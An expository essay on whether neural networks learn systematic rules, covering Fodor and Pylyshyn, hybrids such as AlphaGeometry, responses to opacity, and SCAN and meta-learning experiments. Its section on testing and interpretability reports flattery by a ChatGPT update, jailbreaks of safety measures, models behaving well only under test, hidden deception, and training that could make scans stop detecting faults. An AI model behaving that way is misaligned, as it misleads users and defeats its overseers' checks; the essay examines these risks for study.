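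Experiments on inference are harder for the classical view to explain. In their 1988 paper, Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that the view predicts similar performance on inferences of the same logical type, apart from differences in complexity such as the length of the premises. But in 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox had found a large difference between two versions of a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. In one version, each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the task is to turn over only the cards needed to test a rule such as "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The right choice is the A and whichever number is not a 3, and few people find it. The other version was about whether people drinking beer were over 19. Nearly three quarters of the students tested solved the beer version and none solved the one with letters and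 numbers, although the two rules are about equally long. Some psychologists defend the prediction by arguing that a rule about what people are allowed to do has a different logical form from a rule about what is the case.

It is also unclear how far systematicity extends beyond people who can talk. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, note that the evidence for it comes from speech and introspection, neither of which is available for babies or animals. Fodor and Pylyshyn were "prepared to bet" that any animal able to learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle could also learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger. Researchers can test this prediction for one species and one relation at a time.

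The first premise therefore holds in a modest form. People's grasp of who did what to whom is systematic, but their reasoning depends a good deal on the subject matter. Some gaps in a network's reasoning do not by themselves make it unlike a human mind.

### Structure in a distributed code

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a classical code was the only explanation available. In 1988 they called the idea of adding such structure to connectionist networks "Utopian" because they knew of no serious proposals. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already made numerous attempts, of which Smolensky's was the most explicit.

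In Smolensky's scheme, called tensor product binding, every person and every role is a list of numbers. Let John be (1, 1) and Mary be (1, −1), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of beloved be (1, −1). To put a person in a role, the network multiplies each number for the person by each number for the role. John as lover gives (1, 1, 1, 1), and Mary as beloved gives (1, −1, −1, 1). Adding the two lists gives the activations of four units:

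John loves Mary: (2, 0, 0, 2)
Mary loves John: (2, 0, 0, −2)

No unit stands for John, Mary or either role, but the network can still recover the lover. It splits the list into two pairs, multiplies each pair by the lover's role term by term, adds the products and halves each sum. For the first sentence this gives (2·1 + 0·1)/2 = 1 and (0·1 + 2·1)/2 = 1, which is John. For the second it gives 1 and −1, which is Mary. (A full version would also have a role for the verb.) Any network that can represent one of these thoughts by this method can represent the other.

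Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that a list like (2, 0, 0, 2) doesn't contain John in the way that a sentence contains the word "John". They argued that a missing part can't influence what the system does next. If the network first has to unpack the list, it is implementing a symbol system after all.

Chalmers (1993) answered with an experiment in *Connectionism and compositionality*. Five names or verbs could fill each position, giving 125 active sentences like "John loves Michael" and 125 passive ones like "Michael is loved by John". One network learned to compress every sentence into 13 activations and to expand these back into the sentence. A second network was trained on 75 pairs to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive, without first unpacking it into names and verb. It was right on all of the other 50 active sentences, and it did equally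 well in the opposite direction.

This result counters the claim that nothing can operate on such a code without taking it apart. But it is weak evidence about learning, because the first network was trained on all 250 sentences, including those in the test, and the second on more than half of the possible pairs. Chalmers conceded that people don't need to hear over half of all possible sentences to learn the passive.

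Chalmers also found a flaw in the original argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered networks with one unit per concept, then said that spreading each concept over several units would change nothing. But then the argument applies to every network, including the brain. It would even apply to a network wired up to copy an ordinary computer, which everyone agrees could have a combinatorial code. Chalmers traced the mistake to an assumption that each concept has a fixed place in the network. In Smolensky's scheme, as in a computer, the same concept can appear in different places or forms depending on its role.

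The third premise is about guarantees. A network can learn "John loves Mary" without learning "Mary loves John". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* points out that a symbolic program can do the same, because what it can represent depends on the rules its author gives it. A phrase book, for example, is made of symbols but can contain one sentence without the other. Neither design guarantees systematicity without further assumptions about the rules or the training. Chalmers accepted that connectionists still had to explain why normal development always produces systematic minds, but thought the psychology of the time was too limited to provide an explanation.

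This suggests that a better test for trained networks is whether any training method reliably produces systematic ones, which would contradict the 1988 argument. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) observe in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that a single systematic network would not contradict it, since somebody may have wired it up to be systematic. They think no training method reliably produces systematic networks yet. That judgement depends on tests of compositional generalisation, which check whether a network correctly handles new combinations of familiar parts.

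The second half of the dilemma is a serious objection only if the word "merely" is justified. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* separates two questions that the dilemma tends to merge: whether a network contains some language of thought, and whether it contains one that symbolic AI had already described. A network could have a kind of combinatorial code that nobody had thought of. For anyone who wants to build AGI, a network that learned its own symbol system from examples would be a success, however philosophers classified it. Such a system might also make the network easier to understand, because researchers would have rules to look for.

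### Marcus on variables

The psychologist Gary Marcus made a narrower argument in the late 1990s and in the 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. Like Pinker and Prince, Marcus stressed variables. A rule such as "copy x" must hold even for values of x that the learner has never met. Marcus trained a simple network to copy binary numbers but gave it only even ones, which end in 0, such as 0100 and 1010. People who see a few of these examples expect 1111 to give 1111, but the network typically gave 1110.

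The way such networks learn explains the failure. Gradient descent changes a weight only in proportion to its input. The last input digit was 0 in every example, so the weights leading from it never changed. The correct value for the last output unit was also always 0. Learning to copy the first three digits had no effect on the fourth, because each position has its own weights.

Marcus and colleagues also tested seven-month-old babies in 1999. After hearing sequences such as "ga ti ga" for two minutes, the babies paid more attention to new syllables in a different pattern ("wo fe fe") than in the same pattern ("wo fe wo"). They seemed to have learned something like "the third syllable copies the first" and applied it to syllables that were not in the training. Marcus took this as evidence that infants already use variables.

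Connectionists can easily fix the copying network by using the same weight w at every position, so that each output digit is w times the input digit. Training on the first three digits then brings w to 1, and the network copies the fourth digit correctly even though that digit was never 1 in training. Convolutional networks share weights in this way across an image, and transformers share them across positions in a text. Marcus accepts that such a network can copy, but argues that a designer who makes it treat every position alike has built in an operation over variables. His argument therefore rules out only networks that learn about each position separately, and current language models don't work that way. Finding out whether trained transformers learn such operations requires experiments on their internals.

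Marcus raised a related objection to a network that Jeffrey Elman trained in 1991 to predict the next word in sentences built from 23 words. The network learned that in "any man that chases dogs that chase cats runs", the verb "runs" must agree with "man", despite the plural nouns in between. Marcus argued that it could not apply this to sentences made of new words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steven Phillips replied that classical systems are no better off. Even a program with a perfect rule for nouns can't apply it to an unfamiliar word until that word is classified as a noun.

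### Minsky's case for mixing the two

Defenders of a language of thought have become more modest since 1988. Porot and Mandelbaum describe it as a working hypothesis, and note that many supporters, including Fodor, accept that a mind also uses pictures, maps and associations. Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote *Perceptrons*, had recommended a similar mix for machines. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) called whether symbols or networks were the better approach "simply a wrong question."

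Minsky thought symbolic systems and neural networks were each weak where the other was strong. A logical rule applies only when its conditions match exactly, so it cannot use near misses or analogies. This was why robots could assemble complicated machinery in factories but couldn't help with housework, where objects and situations vary too much for exact definitions. Networks could recognise a pattern from noisy or incomplete input, but they had no proper short-term memory, so they could not explore one alternative, return to the starting point, try another and compare the two. They were also hard to redirect, because a new task generally meant changing all their weights.

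A system with several kinds of representation can switch to another when one fails. In Minsky's example, someone who hears "Mary gave Jack the book" may picture the scene, work out who has the book now, and guess why Mary gave it away. Any of these can help when another fails. To coordinate the parts that handle different representations, Minsky proposed managers that store what each part is useful for but not how it works inside. He therefore expected even a well-designed mind to be full of parts that the rest of it could not understand.

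Minsky called opacity the most serious limitation of networks, because other parts of a system can't access knowledge that is spread over thousands of weights. He concluded that large, uniform networks would eventually stop improving because they have no identifiable concepts to build on, though he admitted that this might happen only at a very large scale. So far the evidence is mostly against this prediction, since transformers with billions of weights are fairly uniform and kept improving as they grew. However, they do have something like the memory that Minsky said was missing, because they can write out intermediate steps and read them later.

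### How AlphaGeometry divides the work

AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and New York University published in January 2024, is a hybrid (or "neuro-symbolic") system. It proves school geometry theorems as difficult as those at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A symbolic engine does the reasoning, using a written list of geometric rules, together with algebra for angles, lengths and ratios. Olympiad problems often require additions to the diagram, such as a new point or line, but the engine has no way to choose useful ones. The possible additions are endless, and most don't help. A transformer with about 150 million weights suggests which ones to try.

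In the simplest example, the task is to prove that if sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC are equal, then the angles at B and C are equal.

1. A person translates the problem into a formal language that both parts of the system can read.
2. The engine applies its rules to the points A, B and C until it can deduce nothing more. It has not reached the goal.
3. The network reads the problem and suggests a construction: let D be the midpoint of BC.
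4. The engine adds D and starts again. BD equals DC because D is the midpoint, AB equals AC by assumption, and AD belongs to both of the smaller triangles. The triangles ABD and ACD therefore have the same three side lengths, so their angles at B and C are equal.
5. If the engine were still stuck, the network would suggest another construction. In practice the system follows hundreds of alternative suggestions at once.

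The engine generated all of the network's training examples. It created random diagrams, deduced everything it could about them, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. Whenever a proof needed a point that the theorem didn't mention, that point became an example of a useful construction. This produced about 100 million theorems with proofs, about nine million of which needed an extra construction.

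AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past olympiad problems, while the average gold medallist would have solved about 26. The engine solved 14 on its own and 18 with hand-written hints about which points to add. Only the engine writes proof steps, so the network could not have proved anything alone, and a bad suggestion from it wastes time but can't lead to a false theorem.

The result supports Minsky's case for a division of labour better than it supports the idea that guessing requires a neural network. In 2025 a program called HAGeo solved 28 of the same 30 problems without a neural network, using hand-designed heuristics to choose extra points. Geometry also suits this sort of hybrid unusually well, because a short list of rules covers most of the subject and a computer can check each suggestion with little computation.

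### Is a language model with tools a hybrid?

In 2026 a language model given a mathematical problem may write and run a program, read the result, draft a proof in a formal language and send it to a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The model and its tools together are a hybrid if that term covers any system that joins a network to explicit symbols, rules, search or a checker. The interpreter that runs the model's code is a symbol system in Newell and Simon's sense. People still disagree about which part is responsible for the system's success.

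In a July 2025 essay, Marcus argued that such systems had accidentally proved supporters of neuro-symbolic AI right. His examples were OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, which do better when they can run code. On this reading, engineers found that networks alone were unreliable at exact calculation and long deductions, and solved the problem by adding the kind of machinery that supporters of the classical view had always said was necessary. The machinery is still symbolic even though the network controls when it is used.

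A connectionist can reply that a neural network that uses symbolic tools is no more a hybrid than a mathematician who uses a calculator. The network learned from examples how to write programs, choose tools and interpret error messages, and nobody gave it rules for doing so. It may also need its tools less as it improves. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two systems, a successor to AlphaGeometry and one that wrote proofs in a formal language for a checker. A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language and used no checker.

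Defenders of the classical view can reply that a written proof is itself a string of symbols, so a model that reasons by writing one is using a notation that people invented. The disagreement here is partly about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that whether the brain processes symbols may turn out to be a matter of degree, and the same could be true of these systems.

Removing a part and seeing what stops working is more informative. AlphaGeometry cannot prove anything without its symbolic engine, whereas a language model without its tools can still write an essay or prove many theorems, but becomes less reliable at tasks such as multiplying two 30-digit numbers. The systems also differ in what controls the symbolic part. AlphaGeometry's designers required every step to come from the engine. When a language model has tools, its own output usually determines whether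 the checker is called, and it often writes the formal statement that the checker tests.

### What symbolic parts make transparent

A person can read, question and change a single symbolic rule without retraining anything. Supporters of hybrids often promise that the symbolic part will make a system easier to understand, but this is less true of a large collection of rules. Minsky described how the builders of rule-based programs would add a rule whenever something went wrong. This worked well at first, but each new rule was more likely than the last to interact with the others in unexpected ways. Suppose a shop's program has the rule "customers over 65 get a discount", and somebody later adds "discounted goods can't be returned". Both rules seem reasonable, but together they prevent older customers from returning anything.

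In the 1980s the Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to work out which parts a computer order required. In 1987 Elliot Soloway, Judith Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that XCON had about 6,200 rules, and that roughly half of them changed every year. Checking every pair of rules for an unwanted interaction would have meant examining some 19 million pairs.

Even one symbolic expression can be opaque. Minsky gave the example

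AB ∨ AC ∨ AD ∨ BC ∨ BD ∨ CD,

where AB means that A and B are both true and ∨ means "or". It takes a moment to see that this says "at least two of the four are true". Written in the same style, "at least ten of these twenty are true" would need 184,756 terms. Every term would be perfectly clear, and nobody would see the point of the whole. What makes an expression readable is that it uses concepts of the right size, and a symbolic notation doesn't ensure this.

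A checker has a different limit, because it makes transparent only what it checks. Anyone with some geometry can follow AlphaGeometry's proof about the triangle line by line, but the proof doesn't show why the network suggested the midpoint of BC rather than another point. That hardly matters here, since the proof is just as good however the system found it. But the checker also can't verify that the formal statement matches what the person meant to ask, so if a language model wrote that statement, somebody still has to read it.

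The difficulty is greater when a network supplies the facts that the rules apply to. A car might follow the rule "if there is a pedestrian ahead, brake" but rely on a neural network to detect pedestrians. The rule is clear, but no one can predict from it when the network will miss a pedestrian.

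## Four views on what to do about opacity

People disagree about what to do with an opaque network, such as one that detects pedestrians for a car. Some would judge it by its results and leave it as it is. A second group hopes to reverse-engineer it, a third would replace it with a model people can read, and a fourth would demand a mathematical proof that the whole system is safe.

### Judging networks by their results

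Hinton has argued that opacity is nothing new, because people can't explain their own judgements either. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he writes a "2" on a piece of paper and asks what makes it a two. When pressed, people name some characteristics, but Hinton can write other twos that have none of them. He thinks radiologists are in the same position when they read a scan. In WNYC Studios' interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, he also says that a word comes to a writer's mind because it fits, and that a writer who is asked why makes up a story that is at best partly true.

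If doctors' explanations are partly invented, a hospital loses less than it seems to by using a network that offers none. It may also gain accuracy and consistency. By 2017 Stanford researchers had a network that identified cancerous lesions as accurately as trained dermatologists. Two radiologists may measure the same irregular tumour differently, which makes growth hard to detect, while a program measures it the same way every time. Medicine already accepts treatments that nobody understands. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes the philosopher Alex John London, who points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that how lithium works is still uncertain after half a century of use.

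One objection in the same work is that doctors owe patients answers about their treatment, which an opaque system can't supply. A more general objection is that tests cover very few of the possible inputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without help from its test driver. A car that fails once every million miles, on average, has a 37% chance of doing the same, so the test doesn't establish that the failure rate is lower than that. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about three million miles. Even then, the result holds only for conditions like those of the test, and other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

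Language models are harder to test because people go looking for inputs that make them fail. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. An update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter people extravagantly and encourage impulsive decisions. According to *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, this became clear only from users' reports, although expert testers had said beforehand that the model felt "off". A network might also behave well only when its input looks like a test. Aspirin can't change its effects when it is being tested, so London's comparison is weakest for the systems that people worry about most.

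A defender can reply that a driving test covers few of the situations a person will meet, and that engineers can at least make tests harder or add a second safeguard. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and fail independently, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. But two networks trained on similar photographs may well miss the same pedestrian. Testing is most convincing where conditions change slowly, nobody is trying to cause a failure, and each failure is small and easy to notice. Measuring tumours fits these conditions better than the work of a general-purpose assistant does.

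### Reverse-engineering the network

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained network's weights and activations to try to work out what it computes. Chris Olah, one of the first to do this systematically, later co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the goal to an MRI scan. Developers would scan a model for problems such as a tendency to deceive, use further training to fix any they found, and scan again. Amodei thinks developers can't find such problems through conversation alone, since asking a deceptive model about its intentions is like asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one.

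Amodei adds that developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on the results of the scan. If they reward the model for a clean result, the scan may stop detecting its faults. The scan is useful only while it remains independent of training.

The best reason for optimism is that networks are easy to experiment on. Anyone who has a network's weights can record every activation, change any of them and repeat the experiment as often as their computing budget allows. Biologists have made progress on living cells with imperfect measurements. Goodfire found that it could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a network trained on DNA. Goodfire also guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time, so the field may still have easy discoveries to make.

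Anthropic has tested the method by having one team deliberately give a model a bad tendency, such as exploiting a loophole in its task, and asking other teams to find out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some of them with interpretability tools. This was encouraging, but those teams knew there was a fault to find, which a developer scanning a new model does not know.

Critics doubt that interpretability research can keep pace with the models. The researchers Horvitz and West warned in June 2026 that capability was growing faster than understanding, and Amodei's own estimates support this concern. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models between 2030 and 2035, but he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in its models sooner, by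 2027. When Amodei wrote, its researchers had found about 30 million features (properties of the input that a network represents) in a medium-sized model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case they had found at most about 3%.

One answer is that better models can do much of the interpretability work. Anthropic already uses a model to label the features of other models, and Goodfire uses AI agents in its research, so progress in capability also speeds up interpretability. Another answer is that partial understanding is useful, because each new method lets developers find some faults they would otherwise miss. Amodei also wanted controls on chip exports to China. He thought these could give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of that time for interpretability. This proposal depends on companies agreeing to wait, and he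 was sceptical that they would.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher, argued that individual neurons are far easier to understand than the field had assumed. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, which reported the argument, cautioned that he might be wrong about neurons, or about what follows even if he is right about them. If the argument holds, the timetable could shorten considerably.

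### Using models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that are readable from the start. She was mainly criticizing the common practice of using a second, simpler model to imitate the black box and explain it. A perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary, but if the simpler model agrees with it only 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are.

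A close imitation can also give false reasons. Most models that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again use age and criminal record but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data Rudin studied, an imitation could reproduce the predictions fairly well by using race. A defendant would then be told "you are predicted to be arrested because you are black", even though the original model did not use race.

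Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
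3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Nobody wrote these rules by hand. A learning program called CORELS searched for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem, but CORELS solved this one in under a minute. Short lists also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one mistake on a form with 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

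The example is limited evidence about neural networks because, as Rudin says, experts designed COMPAS, and it is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin's work on New York City's electrical grid is better evidence. When several algorithms predicted failures from the same data, their performance differed by at most 1%. But the readable models let the researchers find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it had been collected, and correcting these improved the predictions considerably.

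The usual reply is that this works for tables of data but not for language or images. Each column in a table, such as age or number of arrests, already means something to a person. A single pixel means almost nothing until a network has combined it with thousands of others, so a short list of rules about pixels would be easy to read but useless. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) notes that transparent models can struggle to match black boxes. Rudin accepts that deep learning is much more accurate in vision and that "readable" is harder to define there, but thinks designers can still build in some forms of readability without losing accuracy. One approach is to have a model justify its answer by comparing the new case with stored examples.

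Rudin proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box wherever a readable model performs just as well. This would apply to predictions of re-arrest and possibly to credit scores. It would not affect a language model unless someone built an equally good readable one. Rudin is right about many of the decisions that most affect people's lives, but her argument is of little use for the systems that might become AGI.

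### Requiring proof

Dalrymple and colleagues think that experiments can't give enough assurance for the most dangerous systems. They compare AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of engineering later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Their "guaranteed safe" AI has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

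One of their examples is an AI system that decides which DNA sequences a laboratory may order. The world model would relate molecular structure to disease, and the specification would rule out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen. The verifier would approve a sequence only if the risk was provably below some limit.

This approach doesn't require anyone to understand the network, because the verifier can check each output before it has any effect. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable network, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. The physicist Max Tegmark, who helped write their paper, also wants to find out what the network has learned. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes software that extracted the method a small network had learned for adding numbers, rewrote it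 as ordinary code and proved that it works for all numbers. He would make it illegal to build AGI without a quantitative limit on its risk, since companies can't sell drugs without one. London's point about aspirin is compatible with this, because a regulator can demand figures for a drug's safety without asking how it works.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows how to write the world model or the specification for the cases that matter most. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses the same example of DNA, and argues that knowing what a new virus will do to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Existing proofs about machines are much narrower. Engineers verified that the *Perseverance* Mars rover's landing software was free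 of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, says that a world model does not remove the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches the world.

Writing specifications is no easier. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, for example, requires an exact definition of harm. Engineers could substitute something measurable, but a capable system may find ways to satisfy the measure while still doing harm.

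Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If a system is provably safe in the model, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, then the system is safe over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.0001, this bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only about 61% over 5,000. Martinez Suñe similarly replies to Dickson that the approach requires a known level of risk and doesn't guarantee that failures will never happen.

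They also suggest starting with narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make any pathogen on a given list. This avoids having to simulate a body, but it wouldn't protect against unlisted pathogens.

They propose that the world model should allow a range of possible human actions and that the proof should cover all of them. A car's designers could assume, for instance, that a pedestrian may step in any direction at up to running speed. It is much less clear how this would work for a chatbot, whose effects depend on what people come to believe. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, asked how anyone could cover human psychology this way. If the range of reactions is too narrow, the proof will not cover real dangers, but if it is wide enough to be safe, almost any sentence might lead somebody to do harm and the verifier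 would have to block nearly everything.

### The facts that divide them

These approaches can be combined. Dalrymple and colleagues call for a portfolio that includes testing and interpretability, and even Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification included in one. People still have to decide which approaches to rely on when a system is both powerful and opaque. That decision depends partly on how much risk they will accept and partly on some facts that researchers can investigate.

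One question is what the units of a network's computation are. Reverse-engineering can succeed only if the computation divides into parts that people, or an AI system they have reason to trust, can describe. Cammarata thinks most single neurons are such parts, while Olah has said that a large fraction of what networks contain may be unobservable "dark matter". If Olah's fear is correct, adding staff will not produce Amodei's scan, and developers of language models will have to rely instead on tests and on proofs that treat the network as a black box.

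For some purposes, explanations also need to be complete. An engineer repairing a known fault only needs to find its cause, but someone trying to show that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive must know that the explanation leaves out nothing important. In that case, Rudin's complaint about explanations that are right 90% of the time applies to interpretability too.

It is still uncertain how large a network proofs can handle and which requirements people can state exactly. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a model with a few billion weights far too large for today's verification tools. Checking outputs one at a time avoids that limit, but this works only for tasks where somebody can write down what a safe output is.

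## Whether networks learn rules

A rule that covers every verb is far shorter than the weights that carry it out, so a network that had learned such rules would be easier to reverse-engineer and verify. Supporters of the classical view doubt that ordinary training reliably produces such rules. Researchers can test whether a trained network has learned them by giving it new combinations of familiar words and counting its mistakes. They can also look in its activations for parts that combine the way words do in a sentence.

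### A new verb in a toy language

Anyone who learns that "dax" is a verb can follow "dax twice" without practice. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether networks can do the same. They used a small language called SCAN, with 13 words and six actions, in which every command has one correct sequence of actions.

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
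| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

A few rules cover all 20,910 commands in the language. For example, "X twice" means the actions for X followed by the same actions again.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which were then the standard choice for machine translation. One network read the command a word at a time, and a second turned the first network's activations into actions. They tried 180 designs and trained each about five times. The best design got 99.8% right on a random fifth of the commands held back from training. A network trained on only 4% of the commands, about 840, got roughly 93% of the others right. These scores alone don't show that the networks had found the rules.

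A harder test suggests otherwise. This time the networks were trained on "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination, but on "jump" only as a one-word command, which made up about a tenth of all training examples. On commands that combined "jump" with other words, such as "jump twice", the best design on this test got 1.2% right, and the design that did best across all the experiments got 0.08%.

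The networks scored about 90% on the same test with "turn left" in place of "jump". They did better because the action LTURN also appears in the answers to commands like "walk left", so they had seen it in longer sequences during training. JUMP appeared only in the answer to "jump" itself. Lake and Baroni then compared the activations for different commands, using a measure that is 1 for lists of numbers pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated lists. "Run" scored 0.73 with "look", while "jump" scored no more than 0.15 with any other command. The network had grouped the other verbs together without "jump", so whatever it had learned about "twice" didn't extend to "jump".

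More examples helped, but only gradually. After training on eight different combinations with "jump", the best design got 38% of the rest right, and after 32 it got 88%. Someone who had grasped the rule would not need 32 examples. One network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left". The weakness also appeared outside SCAN. Lake and Baroni added the sentence "I am daxy", with a French translation, to the training examples of a small translation network and repeated it 1,000 times. The network then correctly translated only one of eight simple variations, such as "you are not daxy". It got all eight right for "tired", which it had seen in 80 different constructions.

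The test may have been unfair to the networks. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) traces the failure to a real pattern in their training data, which the networks memorised. "Jump" never occurred with "twice", and a learner with no other experience has some reason to think that it never does. The same paper describes a recurrent network that keeps syntax and semantics apart and does much better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a reply to Lake and Baroni, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. A person who hears "dax" for the first time already knows thousands of verbs and has seen many new ones behave like the old ones, whereas SCAN's networks had been trained on only a handful.

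### Practice on 100,000 invented languages

Six years later, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave a network that kind of experience. They first measured how well people do, which earlier writers had mostly taken for granted. Their 25 participants saw 14 examples from an invented language and had to work out ten new phrases, answering with rows of coloured circles. For one participant the words might have these meanings:

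- "dax", "wif" and "lug" mean a red, a green and a blue circle.
- "fep" repeats the circle before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "blicket" puts the circle named after it between two copies of the one named before it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "kiki" swaps what stands on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

The phrase "wif blicket dax kiki lug" therefore means blue, green, red, green. People gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. When they made mistakes, they often used one circle for each word, as if "fep" were a colour too, or kept the circles in the order of the words when "kiki" should have swapped them.

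The network was an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million weights, tiny by current standards, but the training method was new. Lake and Baroni call it meta-learning for compositionality. A program made up a language at random, with four colour words and three words for operations, and wrote examples and questions in it. The transformer read the examples together with a question, and gradient descent adjusted its weights to improve the answer. The program then made up another language, in which a word such as "dax" might mean something else. Because meanings changed across the 100,000 languages, storing them in the weights was useless, and the network could improve only by getting better at working out meanings from the examples it was given.

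Lake and Baroni then fixed the weights and gave the network the same test as the people. When they sampled its answers according to the probabilities it gave them, 82.4% were right. When they took its most probable answers, the best of ten training runs got everything right. The network also did about as well as people on answers longer than any in the examples, with 77.8% right against their 72.5%. Its mistakes resembled theirs too, but this is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had deliberately included human-like mistakes in its training.

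The method also worked on SCAN, where Lake and Baroni kept changing what the words meant during training. A transformer trained in the usual way got 99.27% of the "jump" commands wrong, while one trained with meta-learning got 0.22% wrong. Since both networks were built from the same standard parts, the earlier failure was not a fixed limit of the architecture. But the improvement covered only new words and new combinations of words. On SCAN commands that needed longer sequences of actions than any in training, the network with meta-learning got every answer wrong. It also failed completely on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a similar test of translating English sentences into logical formulas.

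Lake and Baroni concluded that practice helps a network solve new problems that resemble the practice problems, but isn't enough by itself to help with problems that don't. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports another similarity between networks and people. After meta-learning, a network handled combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples. Like people, it did better when the examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

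### Comparing the mistakes

In June 2025, Woydt and colleagues argued that Lake and Baroni's best trained network hadn't learned to be systematic. They re-examined the 200 invented languages set aside for checking it. In 179 of them, the same combination of three operations had already appeared in training under other names. The network might therefore have memorised common sets of operations and learned only to work out which word names which operation.

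That would explain the network's success on the 179, and one way to check is to see whether it does worse on the other 21. This explains less about the comparison with people, because Lake and Baroni had kept the language of the human test out of training, including versions with the words and colours exchanged.

Woydt and colleagues also asked the network every question ten times and examined its worst results. In three of the 200 languages, it was right only 41%, 52% and 54% of the time. In the worst one, "gazzer" meant "three times", as several examples showed. "Fep" meant "twice", but its only example was a colour word followed by "gazzer fep", with six circles as the answer. Since "gazzer" gives three circles, "fep" must double them, because tripling would give nine. The network still often treated "fep" as tripling.

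In other cases the network grouped words inconsistently. A phrase like "red before blue twice" can mean that only the blue is repeated or that the whole pattern is. One of the examples supported the first reading. The network's answers sometimes fitted one reading, sometimes the other, and occasionally neither. Woydt and colleagues would accept a learner that misunderstood a word and then applied the mistake everywhere. They object to lapses that follow no pattern, because a learner with a rule should apply it the same way each time.

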